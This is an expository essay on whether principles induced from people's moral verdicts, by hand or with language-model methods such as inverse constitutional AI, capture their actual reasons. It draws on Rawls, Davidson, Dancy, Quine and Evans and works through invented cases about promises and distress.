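# Do principles induced from moral verdicts capture people's actual reasons?

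## How principles are drawn from people's verdicts

A moral verdict is a person's judgment on one particular case, such as that a nurse did wrong when she lied to a patient, or that a driver who swerved into a fence did nothing wrong. A moral principle is a general statement, such as "lying is wrong", that covers many cases, including ones the person has never been asked about. Principle induction means collecting a person's verdicts on a set of cases and looking for general statements that would have produced the same verdicts. Philosophers have long done this by hand, mostly with their own verdicts. Since about 2024, computer scientists have used language models to do it with other people's choices.

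People want principles because verdicts alone are hard to use. They can use a principle to settle a new case, and critics can argue with it. A philosopher may want to know whether her verdicts are consistent, and a psychologist may want to know which features of a case people respond to. Companies train chatbots on large records of which of two answers people preferred, and they want to know what the chatbots learn from them.

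Inducing principles from verdicts is difficult because a verdict doesn't include the person's reasons. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) make this point about chatbot preference data in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, where each entry records a choice and leaves the reasons for it implicit. The same is true when a person reads a vignette, a short written case, and ticks "wrong". Anyone who induces a principle from that answer supplies a reason the person may never have had in mind.

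### Reflective equilibrium

The American political philosopher John Rawls gave an early and unusually explicit account of how to move from verdicts to principles in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He first restricted which verdicts count. They must come from competent judges, meaning people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts and can imagine having interests other than their own. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision and must feel certain of it, and other competent judges must have decided similar cases the same way. Rawls called the verdicts that meet these conditions "considered judgments". He admitted only real conflicts of interest, not hypothetical ones, which would rule out most of the vignettes moral psychologists now use.

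The next step is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles such that any competent person who applied them consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdict on each one. On his account, the only way to show that an explication fails is to find a considered judgment it contradicts or a case on which it gives no verdict.

Rawls wrote that a considered judgment "does not provide any reasons for the decision"; it states which interest comes first, given the facts. Nor did he offer an explication, a set of principles that reproduces such judgments, as a theory of what caused them. He thought questions about causes were interesting but irrelevant to his purpose, which was to find principles that could justify decisions. He claimed only that the principles *could* be a cause, since somebody who consciously adopted them would reach the same verdicts. He also excluded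 any verdict that the judge had reached through systematic and conscious use of ethical principles, because testing a principle against verdicts it had produced would be circular. So the verdicts he most wanted as evidence were ones that, as far as the judge could tell by introspection, no worked-out principle had determined.

Rawls's later and better-known method, reflective equilibrium, also allows judgments to be revised to fit principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who starts from her considered judgments, looks for principles that would account for them, and revises one or the other where they clash, until they agree. In the narrow version she changes her initial judgments only a little. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories about people and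 society, and she may end up far from where she began. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model of this process and simulated it on a computer. In the simulation, adjusting commitments and theory to each other could improve the commitments.

Principle induction is the one-way half of reflective equilibrium. The verdicts stay fixed, an outsider writes the principles, and the person who gave the verdicts need never see them. That removes a safeguard, because in reflective equilibrium a principle has no standing until the person herself accepts it. Even if she did accept it, that would make it her view from then on but leave open what moved her when she gave the verdicts.

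Philosophers who work on the method noticed a version of the problem long before language models. Norman Daniels worried that a principle matched to someone's verdicts might be an accidental generalization that merely fits the cases at hand, so he wanted independent support for it from background theory. Michael DePaul thought it might be enough to consider a large number of cases. But more cases will help only if the accidental feature and the important one don't always appear together.

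### The five-step recipe

Constitutional AI is a way of training chatbots in which the developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model uses the list to give feedback on answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ran the process backwards, and their procedure has become the usual reference point for later work. Their data are pairwise preferences: an annotator reads two chatbot answers and picks one. They look for the constitution *c* that maximises

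agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*)), subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*,

where *p*ₒ stands for the annotators' original choices, *p*_M(*c*) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows *c*, and *n* for the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. The search has five steps.

1. Propose. A language model reads one pair of answers together with the annotator's choice and suggests several rules that may explain it, each of ten words or fewer and each beginning "Select the response that". By default the researchers do this with two differently worded prompts, to get a wider spread of candidates.
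2. Cluster. Many candidates are near-copies of one another. An embedding model converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups the ones that lie close together.
3. Remove duplicates. From each group the program keeps one candidate, drawn at random.
4. Test. The language model goes back through the pairs and notes, for every surviving principle, which of the two answers the principle would select, or that it does not apply. Comparison with the annotators' real choices gives each principle a count of right, wrong and not relevant.
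5. Filter. The program throws out principles that do not help to reproduce the choices, and principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

To check the finished list of principles, a language model then uses it to make the same choices. On real data, such lists typically reproduce around two thirds of the original choices.

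Reasons come up only in the first step, where the researchers prompt a model to suggest why the annotator selected one answer over the other. The model sees the two texts and the choice but has no information about the annotator. One of the two prompts also states that the annotator was looking for bad answers, whether or not that was true, because Findeis and colleagues had found it hard to get principles about negative traits otherwise. This is a sensible way to get a wider range of candidate principles, but it means that some of them begin as explanations of a motive the researchers made up. Every later step selects for agreement with the choices, so a principle that matches them for the wrong reason passes as easily as any other.

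Findeis and colleagues tested the method on known rules by generating thirty pairs of answers from three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The induced lists often came close to these rules. But the middle-ranked list of six runs included, besides a principle about choosing the cat, one favouring humorous scenes between pet and owner, although none of the rules mentioned humour. It also replaced lemon with "a citrus flavor option", and another list described the ice cream rule as a preference for a tangy treat. Presumably the lemon answers did describe something tangy, and some cat answers were funny.

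When the annotators are human, there is no list of true rules to check the induced principles against. Findeis and colleagues write that their principles may correlate with a person's choices, but that the method cannot establish that the person used them. Their software prints a warning to this effect whenever it produces a constitution. They also expect several different constitutions to fit the same data equally well. Clifford and colleagues found an example in PRISM, a collection of preferences from people of varied backgrounds who had talked with chatbots, often about values and controversial subjects. Two language models each induced a constitution from it. One list leaned towards relationships and understanding the user's concerns, the other towards practical advice and keeping the conversation going. On choices held back for testing, the lists scored 65.7% and 66.0%. Clifford and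 colleagues picked this pair of runs because the scores were so close, so it shows that such ties happen but not how often.

### From chatbot answers to moral cases

The same method can be applied to moral verdicts with small changes. One option is to keep the pairs, matching a case the person condemned with one she excused and treating the condemned case as the one she picked as worse. The other is to have the model apply each candidate principle to each case separately. A principle such as "Lying is wrong" applies only to cases that contain a lie, so the procedure has to excuse, by default, any case that no principle condemns.

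Principles are sometimes drawn from very few verdicts. Findeis and colleagues made personal constitutions for two users of a public chatbot-comparison site, one from nine recorded choices and the other from twelve. These were too few to set any aside for a separate test. A moral psychologist with only a dozen verdicts from a participant would have the same problem.

Moral cases also require more judgment from the model that applies the principles. It is easy to tell whether an answer contains a numbered list, but harder to tell whether an act was unfair or whether somebody's upset amounts to harm, and a language model's own learned views influence how it decides. The effect is considerable even with chatbot answers. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model's overall decisions with a simple majority count over the same fixed list of principles, and the two agreed on 73% of choices.

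The larger change is in what people want the principle for. An engineer who audits training data often needs only a principle that fits the data. Findeis and colleagues argue that a harmful principle that reproduces the data is worrying even if no annotator followed it, since a chatbot trained on the data might pick it up. Someone who wants to tell a person what she values, or to build a system that decides new cases as she would, needs more than fit, because a principle that matches her past verdicts by coincidence will give wrong answers once the coincidence ends.

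### Ana's twelve cases

Suppose that Ana reads twelve vignettes and judges whether the agent, the person acting, did wrong in each. In six of them, the agent breaks a promise and the text describes a victim in distress. In one of these, a woman who promised to drive her brother to a job interview goes to the beach instead, and the story ends with him in tears at a bus stop. The other six vignettes contain neither a broken promise nor a distressed victim. In one, a man takes the last free seat on a train, and in another, a student paints her front door an ugly colour. Ana judges that the agents in the first six vignettes did wrong and that those in the other six did not.

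| | Victim in distress | No distress |
|---|---|---|
| Promise broken | 6 cases, all condemned | no cases |
| No promise broken | no cases | 6 cases, all excused |

The principles "breaking promises is wrong" and "causing distress is wrong" both fit Ana's verdicts. Each applies to six cases, and Ana condemned all six. With a default that excuses every other case, each principle matches all 12 of her verdicts. Comparing condemned cases with excused ones does not separate the principles either, because both identify the condemned case in all 6 × 6 = 36 pairs. They get the same score in the filtering step. Both are also satisfactory by Rawls's 1951 test, since none of Ana's verdicts contradicts either principle.

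Suppose Ana condemns six people, and a model proposes the principle "causing distress is wrong" from her verdicts. This is the induced principle. When asked why she condemned them, Ana says that breaking promises is wrong. This is her stated justification. Which of these two principles the method returns depends on factors unrelated to Ana. The model may have proposed only one of them. If it proposed both, the clustering step may have grouped them together, in which case a random draw eliminated one before any test. If both survived, the final list includes both, and the reader has to choose between them.

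Ana made the judgments, but her account of them may still be wrong. She may have thought of the promise each time and barely registered the tears, or she may have reacted to the brother's tears and afterwards settled on a rule that sounded more respectable. Both explanations predict the same twelve verdicts. So do other rules, such as condemning only broken promises that hurt somebody, or condemning anything that involves either a broken promise or distress. The six condemned agents may also share some other feature, such as a brusque way of speaking that the author of the vignettes gave them without noticing. Two cells of the table are empty because Ana has never judged a broken promise that left everyone cheerful, or a distressed victim to whom nobody had promised anything. The broken promise and the distress are therefore confounded. They vary together, so these verdicts cannot show which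 of them made the difference.

A person's "reason" for a verdict can mean what caused it or what would justify it. In Ana's case, the question is what caused it. Did she condemn the six agents because they broke a promise, because they caused distress, or for neither reason, and what evidence could show which?

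## Reasons as causes and reasons as justifications

Ruth manages a shop. Her employee Tom comes in forty minutes late, and two colleagues have to serve his customers as well as their own. Ruth judges that he did wrong. When her deputy asks why, she sincerely says that it was unfair to the people who covered for him. But if Tom had been her friend, she would have excused him on the grounds that everyone oversleeps.

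"Her reason" could mean three things here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the names that most philosophers now use for them. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or a judgment. The fact that two people had to do Tom's work supports Ruth's verdict even if she never noticed it. Other facts might outweigh it, for instance if Tom was late because he had taken an injured child to hospital. A motivating reason is the consideration on which somebody acted or based a judgment. If Ruth is right about herself, her motivating reason is the burden on the two colleagues, so the same fact is both a normative and a motivating reason. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why she judged as she did, including things she would never cite. For example, the fact that Tom is not her friend helps to explain the verdict,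 but she did not hold it against him, and it does not make his lateness any worse.

Her leniency towards friends doesn't prove that her appeal to fairness is a pretext. She may find the burden on colleagues unfair but overlook it when a friend is responsible. Or she may simply dislike Tom and have chosen unfairness as the most respectable complaint available. In that case, unfairness is a good reason for her verdict but played no part in her reaching it.

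Suppose a researcher has fifty of Ruth's verdicts on latecomers and wants to induce a principle from them. "Leaving colleagues to cover for you is wrong" fails on every friend she excused, while "Lateness is wrong unless the latecomer is a friend of Ruth's" fits all fifty. A method that ranks principles by agreement with her verdicts will rank the second higher, though Ruth would reject it as soon as she read it. The second principle is useful for predicting her verdicts or showing her that she plays favourites. But it leaves out her motivating reason in Tom's case, which was the only thing she had in mind when she judged him.

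### Davidson's argument

Ruth could have had fairness in mind, and been right about it, and still have condemned Tom out of dislike. The American philosopher Donald Davidson built an argument on this difference between having a reason and acting for it in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers at the time, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, held that a person's reasons could not be causes of what she did. Davidson argued that they are causes, in roughly these steps.

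1. Whoever acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and believes that this act is of that kind.
2. A person can have such an attitude and such a belief, and perform the act, and yet not act because of them.
3. An explanation that cites a person's reason therefore needs an account of the word "because".
4. Causation supplies one, and no rival account does as well.
5. So the attitude and belief that explain an act are its cause.

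Davidson calls the pair in step 1, an attitude and a belief, the "primary reason". For example, somebody flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. The attitude can be a settled moral view or a passing urge, and the person need not think the act worthwhile. Davidson imagines a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes that he should.

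For step 2, consider a man who is poisoning Charles. He wants to save Charles pain, and he also wants Charles out of the way. Either wish would make sense of the poisoning, and Davidson adds that the man may be wrong about which one made him do it, particularly as one pleases him and the other does not. So Davidson thought that people usually, but not always, know their own reasons without needing evidence.

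Davidson's opponents would have stopped before step 3. They said that a reason explains an act by showing its place in a larger pattern. A. I. Melden had described a driver who nears a turning, knows that he ought to signal, knows that raising his arm is the way to signal, and raises his arm. Davidson replied that the driver has a reason to raise his arm, but nothing in the story shows that he raised it for that reason. Melden's description also fits a driver who has this reason but raises his arm only to stretch.

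The argument depends mainly on step 4. Davidson defends it by saying that we already understand how a cause explains its effect, and that only a causal account promises to remove the mystery of how reasons explain acts. *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* (Kietzmann 2022) points out that this is an inference to the best explanation. It therefore works only as long as nobody has a better alternative.

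Davidson was writing about actions, and a verdict is not quite an action. Ruth can decide to dock Tom's pay, but she can't in the same way decide to find him in the wrong. *Saying* that he did wrong is an action, and she could have reasons for it that have no bearing on Tom, such as wanting to look strict in front of her deputy. The structure of Davidson's argument still applies to verdicts. Ruth objects to people who burden their colleagues, she believes that Tom burdened his, and she condemns him. All of that could be true even if dislike caused her verdict. This is a worse problem for principle induction than Ana's twelve cases, where two principles fitted the same verdicts. Here an investigator could know Ruth's values, her beliefs about the case and her verdict, find a fairness principle that fits them all, and still have the wrong reason.

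One objection to Davidson bears on whether a single verdict can support a general principle. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré argued that causes imply generalizations and reasons do not. If a man gave way to a threat once, it does not follow that he would do so again in the same circumstances. Davidson accepted that nobody has strict laws linking reasons to actions, and thought nobody ever would, but he denied that we need such laws to say that a reason caused an action. Someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain that it did without knowing a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. On Davidson's view, a causal claim about one event implies only that some law covers it, and that law may be stated in terms of physics or neurology rather than rocks or reasons.

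If Davidson is right, the burden on the colleagues may have caused Ruth to condemn Tom even though she follows no rule of condemning everyone who burdens colleagues. A principle can therefore state the reason for one verdict correctly and be wrong about the next. Davidson also remarks that what emerges afterwards as *the* reason was often one consideration among many when the person acted, and that any serious theory for predicting what people do would have to weigh these considerations against one another. An induced principle that mentions one feature of a case doesn't describe this weighing, even if the feature is the right one.

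### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson himself found a troublesome counterexample to a simple causal account. In "Freedom to Act", a 1973 essay in the same collection, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. The want and belief that caused him to let go are the same ones that would have given him a reason to let go, but he did not let go for that reason, or choose to let go at all. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Discussing the example, Brewer says the problem is that the climber's want and belief cause him to let go without their status as reasons playing any part.

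Verdicts can go wrong like this too. Suppose that seeing the two overworked colleagues reminds Ruth of an old job in which she covered for everybody, and the memory puts her in such a temper that she would condemn anyone for anything. Tom walks in, and she condemns him. The burden on his colleagues caused the verdict and also counts in favour of it, yet she didn't condemn him *for* it. Without the burden, she wouldn't have been in that temper and wouldn't have condemned him. The burden is thus an operative factor, a feature whose presence or absence changes what she says. The principle "leaving colleagues to cover for you is wrong" correctly identifies that factor but is false as an account of her reason.

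The obvious fix is to require that the attitude and the belief cause the act through a course of reasoning in which they support it. This handles accidents that happen outside the person's head. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at his victim, misses by a mile, and startles a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man arguably did not kill intentionally, because the death did not happen the way he planned. The climber's case is harder because the accident happens inside him. We could also require that his want and belief first make him want to loosen his hold, but we would then need to explain how they produced this further want and how it moved his hands, and nervousness could intervene at either step. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

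Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's view that any attempt to specify the right sort of causal history is hopeless. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, would rather give up the causal theory and start from the idea that a person acts when she is in control of what she does. The counterexamples do less damage to Davidson's 1963 argument than Di Nucci's response suggests. They show that a reason can cause an act without being what the person acted on, so causing is not enough. Davidson argued that causing is necessary, and a climber whose reasons did cause his movement is no evidence against that. The counterexamples are a bigger problem for principle induction, because no one has a formula for distinguishing a verdict that Ruth based on a feature from one that the feature merely triggered.

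### Reasons without causes

Davidson's critics have tried to answer his challenge by saying, without mentioning causes, what distinguishes the reason a person acted on from the other reasons she had. Kietzmann finds one answer in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe held that we normally know what we are doing, and why, without watching ourselves or inferring it from evidence, and she called this practical knowledge. On Kietzmann's reading, the reason someone acts on is the one, among those she has, that is part of her practical knowledge. Giving that reason shows how the act made sense to the person doing it. So if Ruth understands her own verdict as a response to what happened to the two colleagues, that is her reason.

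The poisoner is a difficulty for an account that relies so heavily on what a person knows about herself. Kietzmann adds an answer from the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright, who holds that the reason must agree with the person's understanding of herself and also fit her character and biography better than its rivals do. An investigator would then have to look beyond what Ruth says and check, for example, whether she complains about unfair workloads on other days or has been hostile to Tom since he arrived.

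Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, draws a similar answer from Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein once asked his students to imagine that one of them, James Taylor, was walking with him by a river and suddenly stretched out an arm and pushed him in. Perhaps Taylor was pointing at something, or perhaps he subconsciously hated Wittgenstein. To decide, we would ask whether there was a church steeple in view, whether Taylor had ever been unfriendly, what he says about it and whether he usually tells the truth. Queloz thinks such facts help determine what the reason was, as well as helping us find it out. On this account, a consideration is the person's reason because it weighed most in her deliberation, or because it makes the best sense of everything she says and does. What she gives as her reason normally settles the matter, although her wider behaviour can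 show that she was insincere or deceiving herself.

Davidson had already objected that the pattern includes both the reason and the act, and that pointing to it doesn't tell us how one explains the other. Queloz replies that the reason a person acted on stands out from the others because, from the person's own point of view, it trumps them. This is easy to accept for Ruth if she has complained about workloads for years, but harder for the poisoner, whose pity and wish to be rid of Charles may both run through his whole life. Queloz concedes that if a person were changeable enough, there would be no fact about which reason she acted on, but points out that Davidson faces the same result, because Davidson too thought that we can ascribe attitudes only to people whose behaviour is largely consistent.

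Causalists and non-causalists are closer than their labels suggest. Queloz concludes that reasons are not causes, but that explanations that cite reasons are still causal in a wide sense, since they cite features of a person that accompany the events that cause the act. Non-causalists also have to allow that explanations can be mistaken. In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts takes Davidson's challenge to require that a non-causal explanation be capable of being true or false, not just a story that would make the act look sensible.

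Many philosophers in both camps also hold that a person acts for a reason only if she sees something in favor of what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on a radio out of a brute disposition and sees no point in doing so. It seems wrong to say that he has a reason. Some critics deny that the condition always holds, citing people who shout at a broken appliance while knowing that it does no good. But the condition explains what is odd about one possibility in Ana's case, that all six people she condemned happened to speak brusquely. If their brusqueness tipped her towards "wrong" every time, although she sees nothing objectionable in a brusque manner, the principle "brusque people do wrong" would predict her verdicts just as the man's disposition predicts that he will turn on the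 radio. But brusqueness would not be something she held against anyone.

### States of mind or facts about the case

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a reason is. Davidson's primary reasons are mental states, a desire and a belief. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy disagrees. In *Two Ways of Explaining Actions* (2004), he writes that if he helps a woman because she is in trouble and he is the only person around, his reason is that she is in trouble, and his belief that she is in trouble is not part of it. His main argument is that people must be able to act for good reasons. The good reasons for helping her are facts about her situation, so if motivating reasons were always mental states, nobody could ever act for a good reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that reasons are mental states is now in the minority.

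False beliefs are the standard problem for Dancy's side. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so there is no such fact for him to act on. Some philosophers say that he acted on a merely apparent reason. Others, including Dancy, accept that a false proposition can be a motivating reason, which has the strange result that Othello's reason was that Desdemona had been unfaithful, although she had not. On either account, his belief that she was unfaithful explains the murder, while the supposed infidelity is what he held against her.

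Induced principles already have the form Dancy recommends. "Leaving colleagues to cover for you is wrong" is about Tom's conduct, not Ruth's attitudes. False beliefs are still a problem, because a model that applies principles to vignettes uses only the text. Suppose a reader misreads a story and condemns a latecomer for leaving colleagues to cover, when the shop was closed that morning. The model will record that the fairness principle does not apply and count her verdict against it, even though she relied on it.

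Dancy also rejects causal accounts of explanation by reasons, but one can accept his view of what reasons are without following him on this. One can say that Ruth's reason was the burden on the colleagues, a fact about the shop, and also that she judged for that reason only if her awareness of it caused her to judge as she did. This combination keeps Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it, and identifies Ruth's reason with the kind of fact she would cite herself.

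### Three harder verdicts

Lena reads about a man who lives alone, soaks his feet in a saucepan, and later makes soup in it. She answers "wrong". A minute later she takes it back, saying the story disgusted her but he did no harm and she has nothing against him. A model induces "Disgusting acts are wrong" from her first verdict and others like it.

If Lena's disgust produced the verdict, the principle identifies an explanatory reason. Her retraction doesn't settle whether it also identifies her motivating reason. She may have felt sick and, at that moment, taken the filthiness of the act to count against the man. In that case the filthiness was her reason and she has since changed her mind, so the principle is accurate about the verdict but wrong about what she now values. Or the nausea may have led her to answer "wrong" without the filthiness ever seeming to her a point against him, and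 then the principle identifies a cause of her verdict but not a reason of hers. If the nausea came from a blocked drain outside her window, the principle is wrong even about the cause, and inspecting the vignettes could not correct this. A non-causalist could also look for her reason in her wider behaviour. Wittgenstein was willing to credit Taylor with a subconscious hatred if enough of his behaviour pointed that way, so if Lena keeps condemning harmless filth and then retracting, her conduct may eventually outweigh what she says about herself.

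Omar condemns a club treasurer who stole from the till and let a junior colleague take the blame. He would have condemned either act on its own, and both are normative reasons for his verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel case for actions. Someone may vacuum early in the morning both because she has no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, or she may be aware of both reasons and act on only one. If both reasons moved Omar, "stealing is wrong" captures one of them and omits another that was just as good. If he was thinking only of the junior colleague, "stealing is wrong" names a reason he had but did not judge on, which is the gap in Davidson's second step. Because his verdict would survive the removal of either feature, a test that changes one feature at a time could lead us to conclude wrongly that neither moved him.

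Greta condemns her neighbour for felling an old beech because she has lost its shade. A week later she learns that bats had been roosting in the tree. From then on she says that he did wrong because he destroyed a roost, and she would say so even if she got her shade back. The roost was a normative reason against the felling from the start, whether or not she knew of it. It cannot have been her motivating reason on the first day, because she had not heard of it, and what she learned later could not have caused her earlier verdict. A principle about wildlife therefore captures why she holds the verdict now, but not why she first reached it. If a researcher asks for her verdict in the second week, the principle may capture her reason exactly. Experiments in which people sincerely cite reasons they could not have had suggest that Greta herself may confuse her original reason with her current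 one.

The case becomes contentious if Greta knew about the bats all along but gave them no thought on the day the tree came down. Wittgenstein allowed that giving a reason may consist in describing a route to the conclusion, even if one did not take it oneself. If Greta has looked after injured bats for years, and would have mentioned the roost had anyone asked her that morning, then on Queloz's account we can say that the roost was her reason. A causalist will ask whether her knowledge of the roost played any causal role that morning. This is one of the few cases where the two theories give different answers about the same verdict, and further facts about Greta's habits would not remove the difference.

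### What a principle would have to name

Some people who induce principles are interested only in causes. An employer who audits Ruth's decisions needs to know that friendship sways them, and whether she is aware of it makes no difference to Tom's colleagues. For this purpose, a principle only needs to name a feature that causes the verdicts, even if the person doesn't think of it as a reason. Few philosophers of action would call that feature the person's reason, because it may be like the brusque voices in Ana's vignettes, which she did not regard as a reason.

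For Davidson, a feature is a person's reason for condemning an agent only if she held it against the agent and this caused her verdict, but not by provoking a fit of temper. So "breaking promises is wrong" captures Ana's reason only if she took the broken promises to count against the six people and condemned them because she did. Evidence that her verdicts vary with the promises would support the causal condition, and evidence about what she noticed and objected to would support the first condition.

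Anscombe, von Wright and the Wittgensteinians would drop the separate causal requirement. They would ask whether Ana saw the broken promise as what was wrong in these cases, and would check her own account against how she treats promises in the rest of her life. An investigator who follows them would rely much less on a large set of verdicts on vignettes and much more on talking with Ana. On Dancy's view of reasons, the principle should also name the broken promise itself, as "breaking promises is wrong" does, rather than Ana's dislike of promise-breakers.

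None of these philosophers requires Ana to have had the general statement in mind. She can condemn somebody for breaking a promise without having formulated a rule about promises. Whether she is then unknowingly following such a rule is a separate question.

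## Fitting a principle, following it and stating it

"Breaking promises is wrong" fits all twelve of Ana's verdicts. It could also be true of her in three other ways. A process she may know nothing about could detect broken promises and lead her to condemn the people who break them. She could have the rule in mind and check each story against it. Or she could first read it on the researcher's printout and agree with it. If she checks stories against the rule, then something in her applies it, and her verdicts will fit it unless she makes a mistake. Agreeing with the rule afterwards doesn't guarantee that anything in her applies it or that her verdicts fit it, because people can sincerely endorse rules that their own verdicts break.

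### Quine's Danish schoolboys

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the American philosopher W. V. Quine separates fitting, the weakest of these relations, from the rest. He imagines two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one old-fashioned and leaning on the Latin grammarians, the other a streamlined system by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what every boy says, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding them.

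For Quine, behaviour fits a rule when the rule truly describes it, as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. To guide behaviour, a rule must also help cause it, and the person must know the rule and be able to state it. By this standard, "breaking promises is wrong" guided Ana only if she could have stated it and it made a difference to her answers. Being able to state it would not be enough, since a boy might memorise Jespersen's grammar for an exam and go on speaking the English he had picked up from sailors.

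Quine's case is harder than Ana's in one respect, because no sentence would ever distinguish the two Danish grammars. Ana's two candidate principles agree on the twelve stories she has read, but they would disagree about a broken promise that left everyone cheerful. Philosophers call systems like the two grammars extensionally equivalent, meaning that they pick out exactly the same things.

### Rules that people cannot state

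Quine's two relations leave out the implicit knowledge of rules that many linguists most want to describe. Native speakers can tell whether a sentence they have never heard is good English, though few could say what makes it so. Noam Chomsky and his followers concluded that speakers have rules implicitly in mind, so one of two grammars that allow exactly the same sentences can be right and the other wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* raises the challenge that the rules may only describe speakers, as the laws of physics describe a cyclist, without speakers knowing them.

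Quine accepted that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, since they can produce endlessly many. He questioned the claim that they unconsciously prefer one of two equivalent systems and asked what evidence could support it. Evidence about which sentences people accept would not be enough, because the two systems agree on those. He suggested that speakers might be disposed to make or accept certain transformations or inferences and not others.

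He did not think asking native speakers would help. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. A linguist who asks a native speaker which parts are the real ones is asking a question that linguists don't yet understand themselves, because they are still looking for a test of what "real" means here. This is less of a problem for Ana, who knows what it is to mind a broken promise and what it is to mind somebody's tears. She understands the question, though she may be wrong about which of the two she minded.

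Chomsky replied that any scientific theory goes beyond its evidence in this way, and that linguists can look for evidence elsewhere, such as in how children learn to speak. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that this reply succeeded, but argues that it did not. Either way, Quine's demand for evidence was reasonable, and the English philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to meet it.

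### Learning, loss and revision

Evans used a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences such as "John is bald". The blog essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020) compares three theories of this language. The first lists the meanings of the hundred sentences. The second has an entry for each name and each predicate, and one rule for combining them. The third has no separate rule and builds its effect into each predicate entry. For each sentence, all three theories give the same meaning.

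Evans proposed that knowing such a theory tacitly means having a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own entry. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project* that the form of a good theory then depends on the causal structure of the physical states that make up those dispositions. The three theories therefore have different consequences. Somebody who has an entry for each name and forgets one name loses ten sentences, while somebody with only a list can lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine. If they both learn an eleventh name from a single sentence, the first can understand it with all ten predicates, while the second knows one new sentence.

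The philosopher Martin Davies added revision as a way to distinguish the theory with a separate combining rule from the theory without one. A speaker with the rule can change how she understands all hundred sentences in one step by changing the rule, while a speaker without it would have to change ten predicate entries to do the same.

The same test applies to Ana. The table compares two versions of her who follow different principles with a third who has no principle, only twelve separate opinions.

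| | Ana responds to promises | Ana responds to distress | Ana has twelve separate opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: in her new office, a nod counts as a promise | She starts condemning colleagues who nod and then do nothing | No change unless somebody is upset | No change, and nothing to go on when she judges her colleagues |
| Loss: after an illness, she no longer notices distress in stories | No change | She stops condemning people in stories like the six | No change to the opinions she already has |
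| Revision: she decides that promises made under pressure do not bind | She excuses everyone who broke such a promise | No change | She has to reconsider the stories one by one |

Davies himself showed that a pattern of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of a hundred sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on a supply of nutrients. If the supply fails along a row or a column, she loses ten related sentences together, just as if she had forgotten a name or a predicate, even though she never had entries for names or predicates. Similarly, if Ana read the six promise stories on the same evening and later forgot that evening, she would lose all six condemnations together, although no principle connected them.

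Davies turned to revision because he thought the nutrients act without regard to the information in the cells. The blog essay questions whether this solves the problem, since someone may be able to invent a nutrient story for revision too. In Ana's case, revision still seems the best of the three tests. If she accepts an argument about pressure and then excuses exactly those who promised under pressure, an accident of storage is an unlikely explanation, because the subject of the argument determines which verdicts change.

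Crispin Wright raised another objection, that such patterns may show sensitivity to the form of sentences rather than their meaning. In Ana's case, all six stories may contain the word "promised". If she reacts to the word, she will pass many tests for reacting to promises as long as the stories keep using it. Davies's mirror constraint, the idea that a theory should match the causal structure behind a competence, still has defenders, including Alexander Miller in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997).

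Evans did not think that tacit knowledge was a kind of belief, and his reason matters more for Ana than the test does. A rat that once got sick from a food only avoids it. A person who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from her family, or eat a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. Evans held that a speaker's tacit grasp of grammar is like the rat's state, because it shows only in speaking and understanding and doesn't combine with her other beliefs. The blog essay's author concludes that this grasp should not count as knowledge.

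If Ana believes that breaking promises is wrong, the belief should affect more than her answers to vignettes. She might hesitate to promise a lift she may not be able to give, or apologise when she forgets one. If she is sensitive to promises only when filling in questionnaires, none of this follows, and it would be odd to call the promise her motivating reason. Passing the revision test already requires more than Evans's tacit knowledge, since an argument about promises can change Ana's verdicts only if whatever produces them can be influenced by her other beliefs.

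### Rawls and the comparison with grammar

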